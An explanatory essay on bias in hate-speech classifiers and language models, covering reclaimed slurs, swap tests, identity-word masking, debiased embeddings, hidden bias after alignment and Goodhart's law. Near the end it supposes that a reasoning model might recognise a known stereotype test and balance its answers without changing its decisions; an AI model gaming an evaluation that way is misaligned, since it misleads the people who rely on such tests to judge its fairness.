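"Queer" was an insult for decades, and many people now use it to describe themselves. A classifier often can't identify the speaker or the audience from the text of one post alone. Zhou and colleagues' test data included 553 tweets with slurs or reclaimed words. Their published error rates imply that annotators labelled only 14 of these tweets harmless and that the ordinary classifier flagged 12 of those 14.

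*SLAyiNG* (2025), a collection of queer slang, provides further harmless examples. HateBERT, a version of BERT for detecting hate speech, flagged 31.2% of them. A simpler classifier, trained on Jigsaw's toxic comments and used to help filter Dolma, a public pre-training dataset, flagged 7.8%. Reclaimed slurs got the highest scores, but some other slang scored just as high, apparently because the classifiers rated a word of praise according to its older, misogynistic meaning.

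A swap test is little use here because a reclaimed slur has no neutral counterpart, and a classifier should score the same slur differently in an attack and in a joke among friends. There also isn't always a single right answer. Yee and colleagues point out that some members of a group accept a reclaimed word, others don't, and some accept it only from one another. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) argues that automated moderation fails to capture these differences within communities.

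Newer language models still have trouble with reclaimed slurs. GLM, one of the four models in Wang and Song's September 2026 test, wrongly flagged 13 harmless statements about Black people, 8 of which contained reclaimed slurs.

People who challenge hate speech often have to quote it. Another of the four models, MiniMax, misjudged 27 of 173 texts that did this. Its explanations described the words as quoted but still counted them against the text. These errors were spread evenly across the groups under attack, so even a perfect comparison between groups would have shown no gap. The errors affect people who answer abuse, and targets of abuse probably do that more than most.

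Hartmann and colleagues give some idea of how much these cases matter in commercial services. They sampled 928 false positives from five services, looked at which words had raised each score, and sorted the mistakes by hand.

| Type of harmless text | Share of false positives, lowest to highest service |
|---|---|
| Neutral mention of a group | 6% to 27% |
| Description of a hateful topic or event | 9% to 35% |
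| Slur or swear word without hateful meaning | 5% to 23% |
| Opposition to hate speech | 6% to 9% |
| Reclaimed language | 0% to 10% |
| Dialect | 1% to 7% |

A swap test works best on neutral mentions, which made up at most about a quarter of the mistakes. The boundaries between the categories are unclear, since two coders agreed only moderately well. Dialect's share was low partly because the test data contained little dialect. The sample also included only texts that annotators had labelled harmless, so it missed any AAE they had wrongly labelled hateful.

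### Hostile text that names no group

In the data Schäfer and colleagues used, 39% of toxic comments mention none of the 24 identities. One of their examples is "What a piece of human garbage." A classifier that has learned to look for identity terms may score such a comment too low. Missing a personal insult isn't unfair to any particular group, but the same weakness makes the classifier miss attacks that describe a group without naming it. ToxiGen, a dataset of mostly machine-written statements, includes one that ties people's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin.

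Hartmann and colleagues tested the five services on ToxiGen. Perspective API flagged only 1.2% of the harmless statements but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. Microsoft's service missed 63.9% and Amazon's 51.9%. Across the group-level tests, the services often missed hate speech against disabled people. In a sample of missed hate speech, 19% to 28% of each service's cases were implicit, and another 8% to 15% referred to the target by a paraphrase or an unfamiliar name.

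A developer can add a new name to the list once somebody notices it, but an implicit attack has no particular word that the developer could add.

Making the list much longer can make the classifier worse at detecting toxic comments. As a comparison for their own method, Schäfer and colleagues masked 751 words with a strong statistical link to one of the identities, including "world" and "europe". The classifier's F1 score for toxic comments fell from 0.64 to 0.55.

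### Moderation systems in 2025 and 2026

Perspective API, the source of many of these findings, was still running in early December 2026 but will close at the end of the month. Outside researchers will then be unable to test new sentences on it. Jigsaw stopped taking requests from new users in February and offers no help with moving to another service.

Hartmann and colleagues tested five commercial moderation services in 2024. They gave Google's text moderation service 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, half of them harmless. It flagged 385, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones, a false positive rate of at least 92.5%. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did better overall, but all five tended to flag harmless texts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQ people too often.

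Google's service had very high false positive rates on texts about Muslims, but replacing Muslim terms with Christian ones in the swap test barely changed its scores. Hartmann and colleagues suspect that co-occurring words such as "Islam", or paraphrases, caused the false positives. "Islam" is an unlikely cause, because it was on their swap list.

Another possible reason is that "Muslims" and "Christians" raise the score by the same amount, so swapping them doesn't change it. "Christians" was among the five words that contributed most to the service's false positives on HateXplain.

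*Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026) tested two general language models as moderators, Google's small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Zhipu. Each model judged posts from HateXplain using a written policy. The table gives the share of non-hateful posts about each group that the models labeled as hate speech.

| Posts about | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
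| Jewish people | 81.8% | not given |
| African people | 60.9% | 69.6% |
| Islam | 57.9% | 79.0% |
| Gay people | 31.0% | 48.3% |
| Refugees | 23.5% | 47.1% |
| All tracked groups | 40.9% | 54.7% |

The samples were small, with only 137 non-hateful posts in total, and 9 mistakes in 11 posts would give the 81.8% figure. Some of the posts may also have been offensive without being hateful, which would make them harder to judge than an ordinary mention of a group. A learned set of decision rules reduced the overall rate to 16.8% for Gemini and 26.3% for GLM, so much of the problem could be corrected.

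These rates are far higher than in Wang and Song's test, where GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Wang and Song used tidy sentences, whereas HateXplain consists of real posts, which include whatever else people write when they discuss a group. The two tests may have used different versions of GLM or different instructions, but the contrast is a reason not to judge a moderator by tidy sentences alone.

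Recent evidence on dialect is thinner. Okpala and Cheng (2025), in *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, had GPT-4 and Llama 3 label seven hate speech datasets in place of human workers, then trained classifiers on those labels. The classifiers had a higher false positive rate on AAE tweets than on tweets in standard American English. Sap and colleagues had made human workers more lenient by telling them a tweet's dialect. But when Okpala and Cheng gave the language models the same kind of information, the models labeled AAE tweets hateful or offensive more often. Both models are old as of late 2026, and newer ones may respond differently.

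Models also still misclassify some swearing as hatred, which probably contributes to the false alarms about AAE. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), an average of 38% of the tweets with the highest hate scores were merely offensive, meaning that they contained profane or aggressive language but did not target a protected group.

Better language models won't immediately replace the older kind of classifier either. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) explains that running a large model on every post is often too slow and expensive, so platforms typically use it only for difficult cases. If a smaller classifier decides which posts are difficult, a harmless AAE post that it confidently scores as toxic may never reach the larger model.

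## Does the same failure occur in other language tasks?

If Goodhart's law explains the failure in toxicity classifiers, the same failure should occur elsewhere when developers remove the most visible sign of a bias and then check only for that sign. Researchers have studied this in classifiers that predict people's occupations, word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model) and large language models trained to avoid prejudiced statements. A Goodhart effect requires that the measure tracked the bias to begin with, and the evidence for this is stronger in some of these cases than in others.

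### Predicting occupations from biographies

For *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations. Each biography names the occupation in its first sentence and continues in the third person. They removed the first sentence and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest, as recruiting software might do when it searches the web for candidates. They inferred each person's gender from the pronouns, which leaves out people who are neither men nor women.

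Their measure was the true positive rate, the share of people in an occupation whom the classifier correctly assigns to it. The simplest classifier, which used only the presence or absence of each word, recognised 71% of male surgeons but only 54.5% of female ones. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data, but their share of the surgeons whom the classifier recognised was lower:

0.146 × 0.545 / (0.146 × 0.545 + 0.854 × 0.71) ≈ 0.116

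An employer who recruited surgeons from the classifier's results would therefore choose from a pool that is 11.6% women. If each later pool contained only the surgeons recognised in the previous round, and the two rates stayed the same, women would make up about 4% of the pool after five rounds.

The classifier was less likely to identify a woman's occupation correctly than a man's when few women worked in it, and more likely when many did. Most surgeons are men, so a classifier makes fewer mistakes if it treats signs that someone is a woman as evidence against "surgeon", just as a toxicity classifier makes fewer mistakes by linking "gay" with abuse.

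De-Arteaga and colleagues then deleted first names and eleven words, such as "she", "his" and "mrs", from the biographies used to train and test the classifier. They had also tested the original classifiers by swapping the male and female words, leaving out first names. The correlations in this table are between each occupation's gender gap and its share of women.

| Classifier | Predictions that changed in the swap test | Correlation, words present | Correlation, words deleted |
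|---|---|---|---|
| Presence of words | 5.5% | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Average of word embeddings | 12.2% | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Neural network | 4.6% | 0.82 | 0.74 |

After the deletion, the classifiers were certain to pass the same swap test. The gender gaps shrank and accuracy stayed about the same, so the deletion was worth doing. But the gaps were still very large in some occupations, and they still closely followed the share of women in each.

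The remaining text also revealed gender. In a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, a classifier could tell a man's scrubbed biography from a woman's 65.5% to 68.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The most predictive words were "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". De-Arteaga and colleagues also measured the neural network's attention to "women" when it predicted occupations, which is how heavily it weighted the word in its summary of the text. Attention to the word was higher for every occupation once the pronouns and names were removed. The account of omitted variables predicts this increase, but a word can receive attention without changing the prediction, and the network also attended to "women" in occupations with hardly any gap.

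A longer list would have caught those five words, but too many words in the biographies were correlated with gender to feasibly delete them all. The team compares scrubbing to the curtain that hides musicians at orchestra auditions. The sound of a candidate's shoes can still reveal their gender, so some orchestras also roll out a carpet.

### Where the remaining gap comes from

Steed and colleagues used the scrubbed version of the same biographies, so their classifiers did not receive the pronouns. They also trained RoBERTa from random starting weights, without pre-training. This model was right on 80.4% of biographies, compared with 86.3% for the pre-trained version, and the two models' gender gaps across occupations had a correlation of 0.93. Because the model trained from random weights had neither the pronouns nor pre-training, its bias must have come from the other words in the labelled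 biographies. This is cleaner evidence on the role of co-occurring words than the same team's toxicity experiment, in which the classifier without pre-training was hardly usable.

However, those words could produce a gap in two ways. A word like "husband" may be a proxy for gender. Men and women in the same occupation may also have different specialisms, as De-Arteaga and colleagues point out. If the classifier is worse at recognising the specialisms that more women choose, it will produce a gender gap without using gender.

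Steed and colleagues tried to break the link between gender and occupation by removing biographies of the majority gender until each occupation was more balanced. The pattern of gaps hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.94 between the gaps before and after balancing. That is surprising if the classifier uses words like "husband" only because they help it guess the occupation in the training data. Real differences between men's and women's biographies could explain the result, as could associations the model learned in pre-training.

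Panda and colleagues also tested their repair on this task, fine-tuning BERT with different sets of words masked in the training data. Each gap below is a root mean square, the square root of the average squared gap across the 28 occupations.

| Masked in the training data | Gender gap, percentage points | Correlation with share of women | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.5 | 0.82 | 86.0% |
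| Identity words | 10.3 | 0.72 | 85.9% |
| Identity words and co-occurring words | 8.8 | 0.73 | 84.4% |
| 30% of all words, at random | 11.0 | 0.74 | 85.4% |

Masking only the identity words made no detectable difference in the toxicity task, but here it seems to cut the gap by more than a quarter. It is unclear what this row measures, because Panda and colleagues write that they used a version of the data in which underscores had already replaced names and pronouns. The identity words in this task are the pronouns, so there should have been nothing left to mask. The first row may come from biographies that still had their pronouns. Its correlation of 0.82 matches the one De-Arteaga and colleagues found for their neural network with pronouns present, and the second row's 0.72 is close to their 0.74 without them. If so, the improvement is the ordinary benefit of scrubbing, but otherwise it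 has no obvious explanation.

The comparison between the second and third rows doesn't depend on this. Masking the co-occurring words as well reduced the gap by another 1.5 points, a smaller improvement than in toxicity detection, where the same step halved false positives on real comments. This extra masking did not weaken the correlation with the share of women. Masking random words worked nearly as well as masking the identity words, so some of the benefit may come from making the classifier rely less on any single word.

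The repair probably helped less here because the co-occurring words are often good evidence of a person's job. Panda and colleagues' search linked "husband" and "yoga" with women's biographies, and "software", "computers" and "technology" with men's. The 28 occupations included yoga teacher and software engineer, so some of these words are useful for predicting a job, whereas a word like "islam" is no reason to call a comment toxic. The swap test fails as a measure of fairness for much the same reason in both tasks, but in the biographies it is harder to say how much of the remaining gap is unfair.

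### Word embeddings with a gender score of zero

Word embeddings provide a closer match to Goodhart's law. An embedding places words with similar uses near each other, and those uses include stereotypes. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed measuring a word's gender bias by how far its embedding points from "she" towards "he". If **w** is the word's embedding and **g** is the gender direction, both scaled to length 1, then

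gender score = **w** · **g**, where **g** points in the direction of **he** − **she**

A word like "nurse" should score near zero, since nurses can be of any gender, but it scored on the female side. The scores agreed well with social stereotypes, so they were a useful measure.

The same team then removed the bias as the measure defined it. For every word that is not gendered by definition, as "mother" is, they subtracted the part of the embedding that lies along the gender direction:

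**w**′ = **w** − (**w** · **g**)**g**

The new score, **w**′ · **g**, is exactly zero. In 2018, Zhao and colleagues instead trained embeddings from scratch, pushing gender information into the last number of each list so that a developer could leave that number out.

*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) tested whether the adjusted embeddings still separated stereotypically "male" words from "female" ones. The words were neutral by definition but had strong gender scores in ordinary embeddings. In one test, a program sorted the 1,000 most biased words into two clusters without gender labels. In another, a classifier trained on 1,000 words predicted the original gender association of 4,000 others.

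| Accuracy | Bolukbasi method: before | After | Zhao method: ordinary embeddings | Adjusted embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two clusters match gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Predicting gender of other words | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

Guessing would give 50%. The adjusted embeddings therefore still contained most of the gender information.

The algebra shows why. After the subtraction, the similarity between two words **u** and **v** is

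**u**′ · **v**′ = **u** · **v** − (**u** · **g**)(**v** · **g**)

Suppose "nurse" and "receptionist" have a similarity of 0.60 and each has a gender score of −0.2. Subtracting the gender component lowers their similarity by only 0.04, to 0.56, and scaling the embeddings back to length 1 raises it to 0.58. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg counted how many of each word's nearest neighbours were stereotypically male. The correlation between this count and the original gender score was 0.74 before the Bolukbasi adjustment and 0.69 afterwards.

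All three parts of the Goodhart explanation apply here. The gender score was correlated with a wider pattern of stereotypes, researchers acted directly on the score, and they could then learn little about the pattern from a score of zero. Gonen and Goldberg also describe the causal structure, writing that the gender direction can be used to measure a word's association with gender but "does not determine it". Acting directly on the score is metric manipulation in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense, although nobody intended to cheat. Full scrubbing is a nearly exact parallel, since it also guarantees a perfect score whatever else remains.

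The embedding experiments did not test decisions about people. Gonen and Goldberg warn that a classifier for CVs could pick up on the remaining patterns, but they did not train one. Steed and colleagues came closer with their experiments on biographies. Before fine-tuning RoBERTa, they used a related method to subtract gender from its word embeddings. This reduced the model's preference for "he" or "she" in sentences such as "she is a surgeon", as intended. After fine-tuning, however, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise surgeons with he/him pronouns as those with she/her pronouns. Even when the team subtracted 50 times the normal amount, the pattern of gender differences across occupations had a correlation of 0.96 with the original.

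This doesn't prove that stereotypes hidden in the embeddings caused the gap, because the classifier could have learned the same stereotypes from the labelled biographies during fine-tuning, even if the embeddings were clean. Steed and colleagues' statistical analysis favours that explanation. An occupation with a 10% higher share of she/her biographies in the training data had a 6.5% higher ratio of women's to men's true positive rates, while a large reduction in the pronoun preference was associated with a change of only 0.5% in that ratio. So the pronoun preference also stopped being a good measure of the final classifier's fairness, but in this case because it measured bias before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning brought the bias back.

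Later methods remove more than one direction. INLP repeatedly finds directions that reveal gender and subtracts them, while R-LACE is designed to leave nothing from which a linear classifier could recover gender. Panda and colleagues quote results from an earlier paper in which these methods left gender gaps of 11.3 to 11.7 percentage points in the biographies task. Their own unrepaired BERT had a gap of 14.5 points. The correlation with the share of women stayed at about 0.79. A more thorough test for hidden gender information therefore seems to help reduce the gap, but a model that passes it can still treat men and women differently.

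### Language models that avoid prejudiced statements

After pre-training, developers usually train a large language model further to give answers that people prefer. This step, called alignment, makes models much less likely to express open prejudice. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, confirmed this with standard tests. In one, when the text didn't contain the answer to a question about two people, GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time instead of relying on a stereotype.

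Such tests measure what a model writes when a question makes the group obvious. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) used a test that never mentions race. The researchers gave models a tweet in either African American English or standard American English, followed by a prompt such as "a person who says this tends to be", and compared how probable words like "intelligent" and "lazy" were as the next word. One version used 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning, so only the dialect differed. The method resembles a swap test, but it changes the dialect of a whole text.

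The 12 models in the study associated AAE with traits more negative than those Americans associated with African Americans in any of the comparison surveys, which date back to 1933. Other dialects and random errors did not produce the same stereotypes strongly enough to explain the result. Dialect also affected decisions in invented court cases where the only evidence was a statement by the defendant. The models chose to convict in 68.7% of cases when the statement was in AAE and 62.1% when it was in standard American English. For defendants already guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases with AAE and 22.8% with standard American English.

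To see what alignment had changed, the team compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which was trained on human feedback. They rated the traits each model most strongly associated with a group on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| Test | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt names African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Prompt contains AAE and names no group | −1.15 | −1.03 |

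The model's direct descriptions became much more positive, while its associations with AAE hardly changed. A developer who tested only the direct descriptions would have concluded that most of the problem was gone. Larger models also had less open prejudice and more dialect prejudice than smaller ones.

But it is doubtful that alignment broke a relation between the two measures, as Goodhart's law requires, because they were already far apart in GPT-3. RoBERTa and the language model T5, which were not trained on human feedback, also gave direct descriptions more positive than any in the human surveys and had very negative associations with AAE. The direct descriptions may never have been a good guide to dialect prejudice. The comparison also involves only two models, and they may differ in other ways besides their use of human feedback. Still, it shows that improving one measure left the other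 unchanged, and the practical danger is the same as with a perfect swap score.

Bai and colleagues looked for hidden bias by giving models a list of words and asking them to pair each with one of two names or groups. A gender test, for example, might use words about weddings and offices and the names Julia and Ben. The score is the share of wedding words paired with Julia, plus the share of office words paired with Ben, minus 1. An even split gives 0 and a perfect match with the stereotype gives 1. In one response about race, GPT-4 paired all eight positive words with "white" and all eight negative words with "black". Across eight aligned models, the team found bias for 19 of 21 stereotypes.

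Bai and colleagues also tested whether the word pairings predicted decisions. In one scenario, GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a Black and a white job candidate, then recommended one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial post. More often than not, it recommended the Black candidate for the secretarial post. When the pairing task and a decision were in the same prompt, an association score one point higher went with 2.7 times the odds of a decision against the marginalised group. That probably overstates how well the score would predict decisions in practice, because the decisions closely resembled the word tests, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge, and the model had completed the pairing just before each decision. GPT-4 was also less biased when it assessed one person at a time instead of choosing between two. A content moderator assesses one post at a time, so these results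 don't transfer directly to toxicity detection.

### Does alignment increase hidden bias?

Bai and colleagues tested only aligned models, so they could not tell whether alignment had made the associations weaker or stronger. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after alignment. This comparison is cleaner than one between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 because both versions of Llama had the same pre-training. In prompts about whether the model agreed with a statement linking "black" to something negative, agreement fell from 49.6% to 8.1% after alignment. But when the model had to pair words, the share of responses that linked "black" with negative words, guilt or weapons rose from 64.1% to 91.4%, compared with the 50% expected of an unbiased model.

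On these figures, alignment improved the visible measure and made the hidden bias worse. Sun and colleagues propose that the aligned model reads "black" and "white" as colours when the context is ambiguous, so it doesn't apply whatever it learned about avoiding racial stereotypes. When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced the two words, the biased share in the aligned model was only 38.5%. When the prompt made clear that the words meant colours, it was 93.6%, almost the same as with no clarification.

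They tested this explanation on the smaller Llama 3 8B by copying its internal representation of "black" or "white" from a word-pairing prompt into a new prompt that asked whether a word referred to race or colour. In the aligned model, this made "colour" more likely relative to "race", about as much as copying from a prompt explicitly about colours did. In the model before alignment, it made little difference either way.

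Making the model more likely to interpret "black" and "white" as references to race reduced the bias. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the aligned 8B model on 431 examples in which ambiguous uses of these words received answers about race. The share of biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 42.4%, and open agreement with stereotypes also fell. Some fine-tuned versions failed to give a clear answer to up to 17.4% of questions in a separate test, compared with 0.7% before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning only the earlier layers kept the share of unclear answers to 3.7% and reduced biased pairings just as well.

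This resembles Wang and Song's toxicity finding that models seem to need information about groups to recognise hate. Hiding the group from a model, or training it in a way that makes it overlook the group, can also remove what it needs to avoid a stereotype. Bai and colleagues similarly write that a model with no associations at all might be unable to detect stereotypes.

Still, the rise from 64.1% to 91.4% is weaker evidence of growing racial bias than it first appears. If the aligned model does treat "black" as a colour, then pairing it with "awful" may reflect what people write about darkness and light. Sun and colleagues count the pairing as bias because a reader could plausibly take it as racial. That is a reasonable standard for judging what a model writes, but it is weaker evidence of how the model would treat people. When names made race clear, the bias against Black people was absent.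 The agreement rate before alignment, 49.6%, is also close to chance, so that measure may have contained little information about bias.

Newer models can reason before they answer, which sometimes reduces the hidden bias. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) gave Bai and colleagues' word-pairing test to four model families with and without reasoning. They used the 15 stereotypes that had shown consistent bias in the earlier work and ran each test 50 times.

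| Model family | Bias score without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (GPT-4.1 and o3) | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The scores for GPT and Claude fell by more than two thirds, while the small changes for Gemini and Llama could be due to chance. The GPT comparison involves two different models, so reasoning may not be the only cause there. The Claude and Gemini comparisons changed only the reasoning setting, yet Claude's score fell sharply while Gemini's barely changed. Alignment therefore doesn't leave every model with a fixed amount of hidden bias.

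A smaller result supports the same conclusion. Bai and colleagues found that GPT-4 largely failed to detect bias in its own responses when asked to check them. But in *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT immediately identified the bias in its word associations when prompted to reconsider them.

Reasoning helped most with stereotypes that are easy to recognise, such as those linking Black people with guilt or women with family. It made no detectable difference for skin tone or weight, where the words ("dark", "light", "fat", "thin") have many uses unrelated to people. This fits Sun and colleagues' explanation, since a model can only correct a stereotype if it interprets the words as referring to people. Reasoning also did not reduce associations with no social meaning, such as the negative tone of "cause", which often appears near words like "damage".

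A less encouraging explanation of the same pattern is that a model that reasons may recognise a famous stereotype test and balance its answers, without changing how it would treat Julia and Ben in a hiring decision. Apsel and Jones measured word pairings, and Bai and colleagues found that pairings were linked to decisions in models that answered without extended reasoning. If reasoning evens out the pairings but not the decisions, the word-pairing test will stop being a useful warning of biased decisions, failing in the same way as the measures it was meant to improve on.

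## Is Goodhart's law the right explanation?

By 2011, fairness researchers had explained why deleting an attribute can leave discrimination in place, and their explanation doesn't involve measures or targets. Biased labels and pre-training can also explain some of the cases in which removing identity words fails. Goodhart's law is needed only if it explains something these accounts don't.

### Fairness through unawareness

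*Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) gives a standard definition of "fairness through unawareness", under which an algorithm is fair as long as it doesn't explicitly use protected attributes, such as race or sex, to make decisions. Any predictor that leaves the attribute out meets this definition, just as any fully scrubbed classifier passes the swap test. *Fairness Through Awareness* had already rejected the idea, under the name "fairness through blindness", because other features can encode the attribute. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) still describes unawareness as generally insufficient, though it reduces explicit bias.

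This explanation predicted the trouble with masking. In the paper that introduced the swap test for toxicity models, Garg and colleagues warned that a masked model may still discriminate through other signals associated with the identity term. They based the warning on *Fairness Through Awareness*.

The omitted-variable explanation also works whatever the developer's motive. A developer who deleted identity words just to save storage space would get the same unfair classifier as one who deleted them to pass a test. The formula for omitted variables also predicts how much weight a co-occurring word gains when a listed word is removed, which Goodhart's law does not.

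Redundant encodings explain why a classifier can stay unfair after the group's name is deleted, and Goodhart's law explains why its test score no longer reveals the unfairness. In the earlier example of 10,000 comments, deleting the name left a group gap in false positives of 79 percentage points. Suppose a second developer keeps the name but collects enough harmless comments that those about the group are no more toxic than the rest. Neither the name nor the unlisted word then helps to predict toxicity, so this classifier has a group gap of zero. Both classifiers have a swap gap of zero, so that score can't distinguish the one with the 79-point group gap from the one with none.

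### Did any relation actually break down?

A sceptic could reply that the swap test only ever measured part of the unfairness, so nothing collapsed when developers targeted it. Garg and colleagues' results fit that reading surprisingly well. Across their six training methods, a straight line describes the relation between the two gaps:

gap in false positives ≈ 0.039 + 0.27 × swap gap

The correlation is 0.96. On this reading, about half of the ordinary model's gap in false positives came from the listed words, and pushing the swap gap to zero removed that half. The remaining 0.039 was there from the start, and the swap test never measured it. Some of it may be due to chance, since groups with few test comments will differ in their measured error rates even under a perfectly fair classifier.

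By Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, a measure that is incomplete but stays equally incomplete does not show a Goodhart effect. But there are only six points, and three of them are bunched near zero. All six models also learned from the same Wikipedia comments, so the part that the swap test missed was unlikely to vary much. With comments from several sources, that part might be larger wherever the swap gap was larger, and masking would then hide a real warning.

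Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues later improved BERT's swap score for race, but the gap in false positives grew, which is hard to explain with a fixed remainder. It looks more like the relation between the score and the gap breaking down, although the evidence is weak because the gap for religion hardly moved.

### Were the labels wrong?

A classifier learns to reproduce its labels. If annotators wrongly mark harmless posts from one group as toxic, the classifier will tend to flag such posts too, and deleting identity words doesn't correct the labels.

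Biased labels can also keep error rates from revealing the problem. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* proposed equalized odds, a standard that requires the same false positive rate and the same true positive rate for every group. A classifier that matches every label always meets this standard. Suppose annotators label 50 of 150 harmless posts in some dialect as toxic. A classifier that copies the labels flags those 50. Measured against the labels, its false positive rate is 0 out of 100, but its real rate is 50 out of 150, or 33%.

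Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, give the example of a company that trains a model to predict job applicants' future performance reviews, then uses the same kind of reviews to check that the model is fair. Performance reviews often discriminate, so the model can pass the check by repeating the reviewers' prejudice. The problem here is a bad measure rather than a Goodhart effect, because the reviews were biased before anyone optimised anything. In 69% of the benchmark datasets they examined, the label was a doubtful substitute for what its users wanted to know.

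For African American English, biased labels are the best available explanation. Annotators were more lenient when they knew the dialect, and relabelling tweets worked better than any automatic method.

The case is much weaker for "gay" in the Wikipedia data. Google's second audit found that the labels on comments with identity terms were correct. Auditors can share the original annotators' blind spots, and Steed and colleagues list annotators' prejudices among the factors that could have distorted their own results. But template sentences avoid this problem because researchers write them to be plainly harmless or plainly toxic, and BERT still flagged nearly every harmless template containing "gay".

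Fawkes and colleagues also describe selection bias, which fits the Wikipedia data better. It arises when the data covers only part of the population on which people will use the model, and they found it in 85% of the datasets. The Wikipedia researchers had added comments by blocked users, so the collection would misrepresent how people use the word "gay" even if every label were right.

Changing the input can in principle help with biased labels. Isley, Gaebler and Goel's formula implies that a model inherits less of the labels' bias if its input reveals less about the group. If nothing in a post revealed the group, the classifier could not single it out, and the wrong labels would raise everyone's scores a little instead. This is impractical for a dialect because too many words reveal the group.

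### Which measure failed in the pre-trained models?

After Steed and colleagues removed identity words from RoBERTa's fine-tuning data, the model still classified the single word "gay" as toxic. The natural explanation is pre-training. Biased labels on comments containing "gay" can't easily explain the result, because the word was no longer in the fine-tuning data. Co-occurring words can't explain it directly, because the input contained no other words.

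The count of identity words in the training data failed as a measure. It had tracked false positives across terms, but when the team removed every toxic mention, the ranking of terms by false positives hardly changed. This is close to the collapse that Goodhart originally described. The swap test did not fail, since it stays informative when developers scrub only the training data.

The collapse may have been incomplete. In the scrubbed models, fewer mentions were still associated with lower false positive rates, so the count was not necessarily useless.

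Removing toxic mentions from the training data lowers the count and also removes a possible cause of the classifier's unfairness, whereas tampering with a gauge changes only the reading. Manheim and Garrabrant describe cases where a goal has several causes and the measure is related to only some of them. Here the causes include the labelled comments and pre-training, either of which can produce much of the bias on its own.

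This explains why scrubbing worked in the model without pre-training. Removing the identity words took away one cause of unfairness, and the other was never present. Goodhart's law is compatible with this success, since targeting a measure can work if it covers everything important to the goal. But a developer can only know that in advance by knowing what causes the unfairness, and then the prediction comes from the causal account. A version of Goodhart's law that fits both the success and the failure, but can't be used to predict when each will happen, would not explain either result.

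The success is harder to reconcile with redundant encodings, because any co-occurring words left in the training comments should have preserved some of the old pattern. Either the team deleted whole comments, or the classifier was too poor to use those words. Their occupation classifier supports the second explanation, because it worked reasonably well and kept its gender gaps, even though it also lacked pre-training.

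### Is "Goodhart's law" too loose a term?

Goodhart's law would explain very little if it covered every disappointing measure. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, an online post about Garrabrant's four variants of the law, argues that the regressional variant isn't Goodhart's law at all. Height was an imperfect guide to basketball ability before anyone used it to choose players. If a seven-foot player is still better on average than a six-foot one, choosing tall players has not made height a worse guide.

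The post also calls the adversarial variant too broad, and its author was at first unhappy that this variant is about agents while the others are about statistics. It is hard to prove that categories defined in different terms are separate or complete. In a reply, Manheim pointed to later work and agreed that the adversarial variant was less clear than the others. Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge in their paper that the categories "do not match what was originally discussed" as Goodhart's law.

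These criticisms don't refute the causal variant, which fits scrubbing best. But the post also suggests a stricter definition, which would reserve the term for failures beyond the obvious error of using an imperfect measure. If the swap test never measured co-occurring words, the unfairness they cause is that kind of error, and the stricter definition would exclude it. The definition would include it if a small swap gap used to be evidence that the co-occurring words were harmless too, but no longer was after masking.

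### The weak and strong versions

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) try to make the law mathematically precise in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They start from a measure *M* that equals the goal *G* plus noise, then rank candidates by *M* and keep only the top few. Whether *M* and *G* still rise together among those few depends on how often the noise takes extreme values.

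| Goal | Noise | Correlation of *M* and *G* among the top candidates | Average goal as selection becomes stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Shrinks towards zero very slowly | Keeps rising |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Exponential | Zero beyond a certain point | Levels off |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Power law (occasionally enormous) | Becomes negative, then approaches zero | Rises, then falls back to where it began |

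They call the law weak when further optimisation is useless and strong when it does harm. The strong version is the surprising one. Suppose large values *x* of the noise become rarer in proportion to *x*^−*β*. A candidate with goal *g* that passes a high cut-off *m* then has an expected score of

*m* + (*m* − *g*) / (*β* − 2)

With *m* = 2 and *β* = 3.5, that is 3.33 for the worst possible candidate (*g* = 0) and 2.67 for the best (*g* = 1). The worst candidate needs more luck to pass, and with this kind of noise, candidates that need a lot of luck tend to overshoot by more. The highest scores therefore go to bad candidates. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that keeping fewer than the top 14% can be counterproductive even when the correlation between measure and goal is 0.99.

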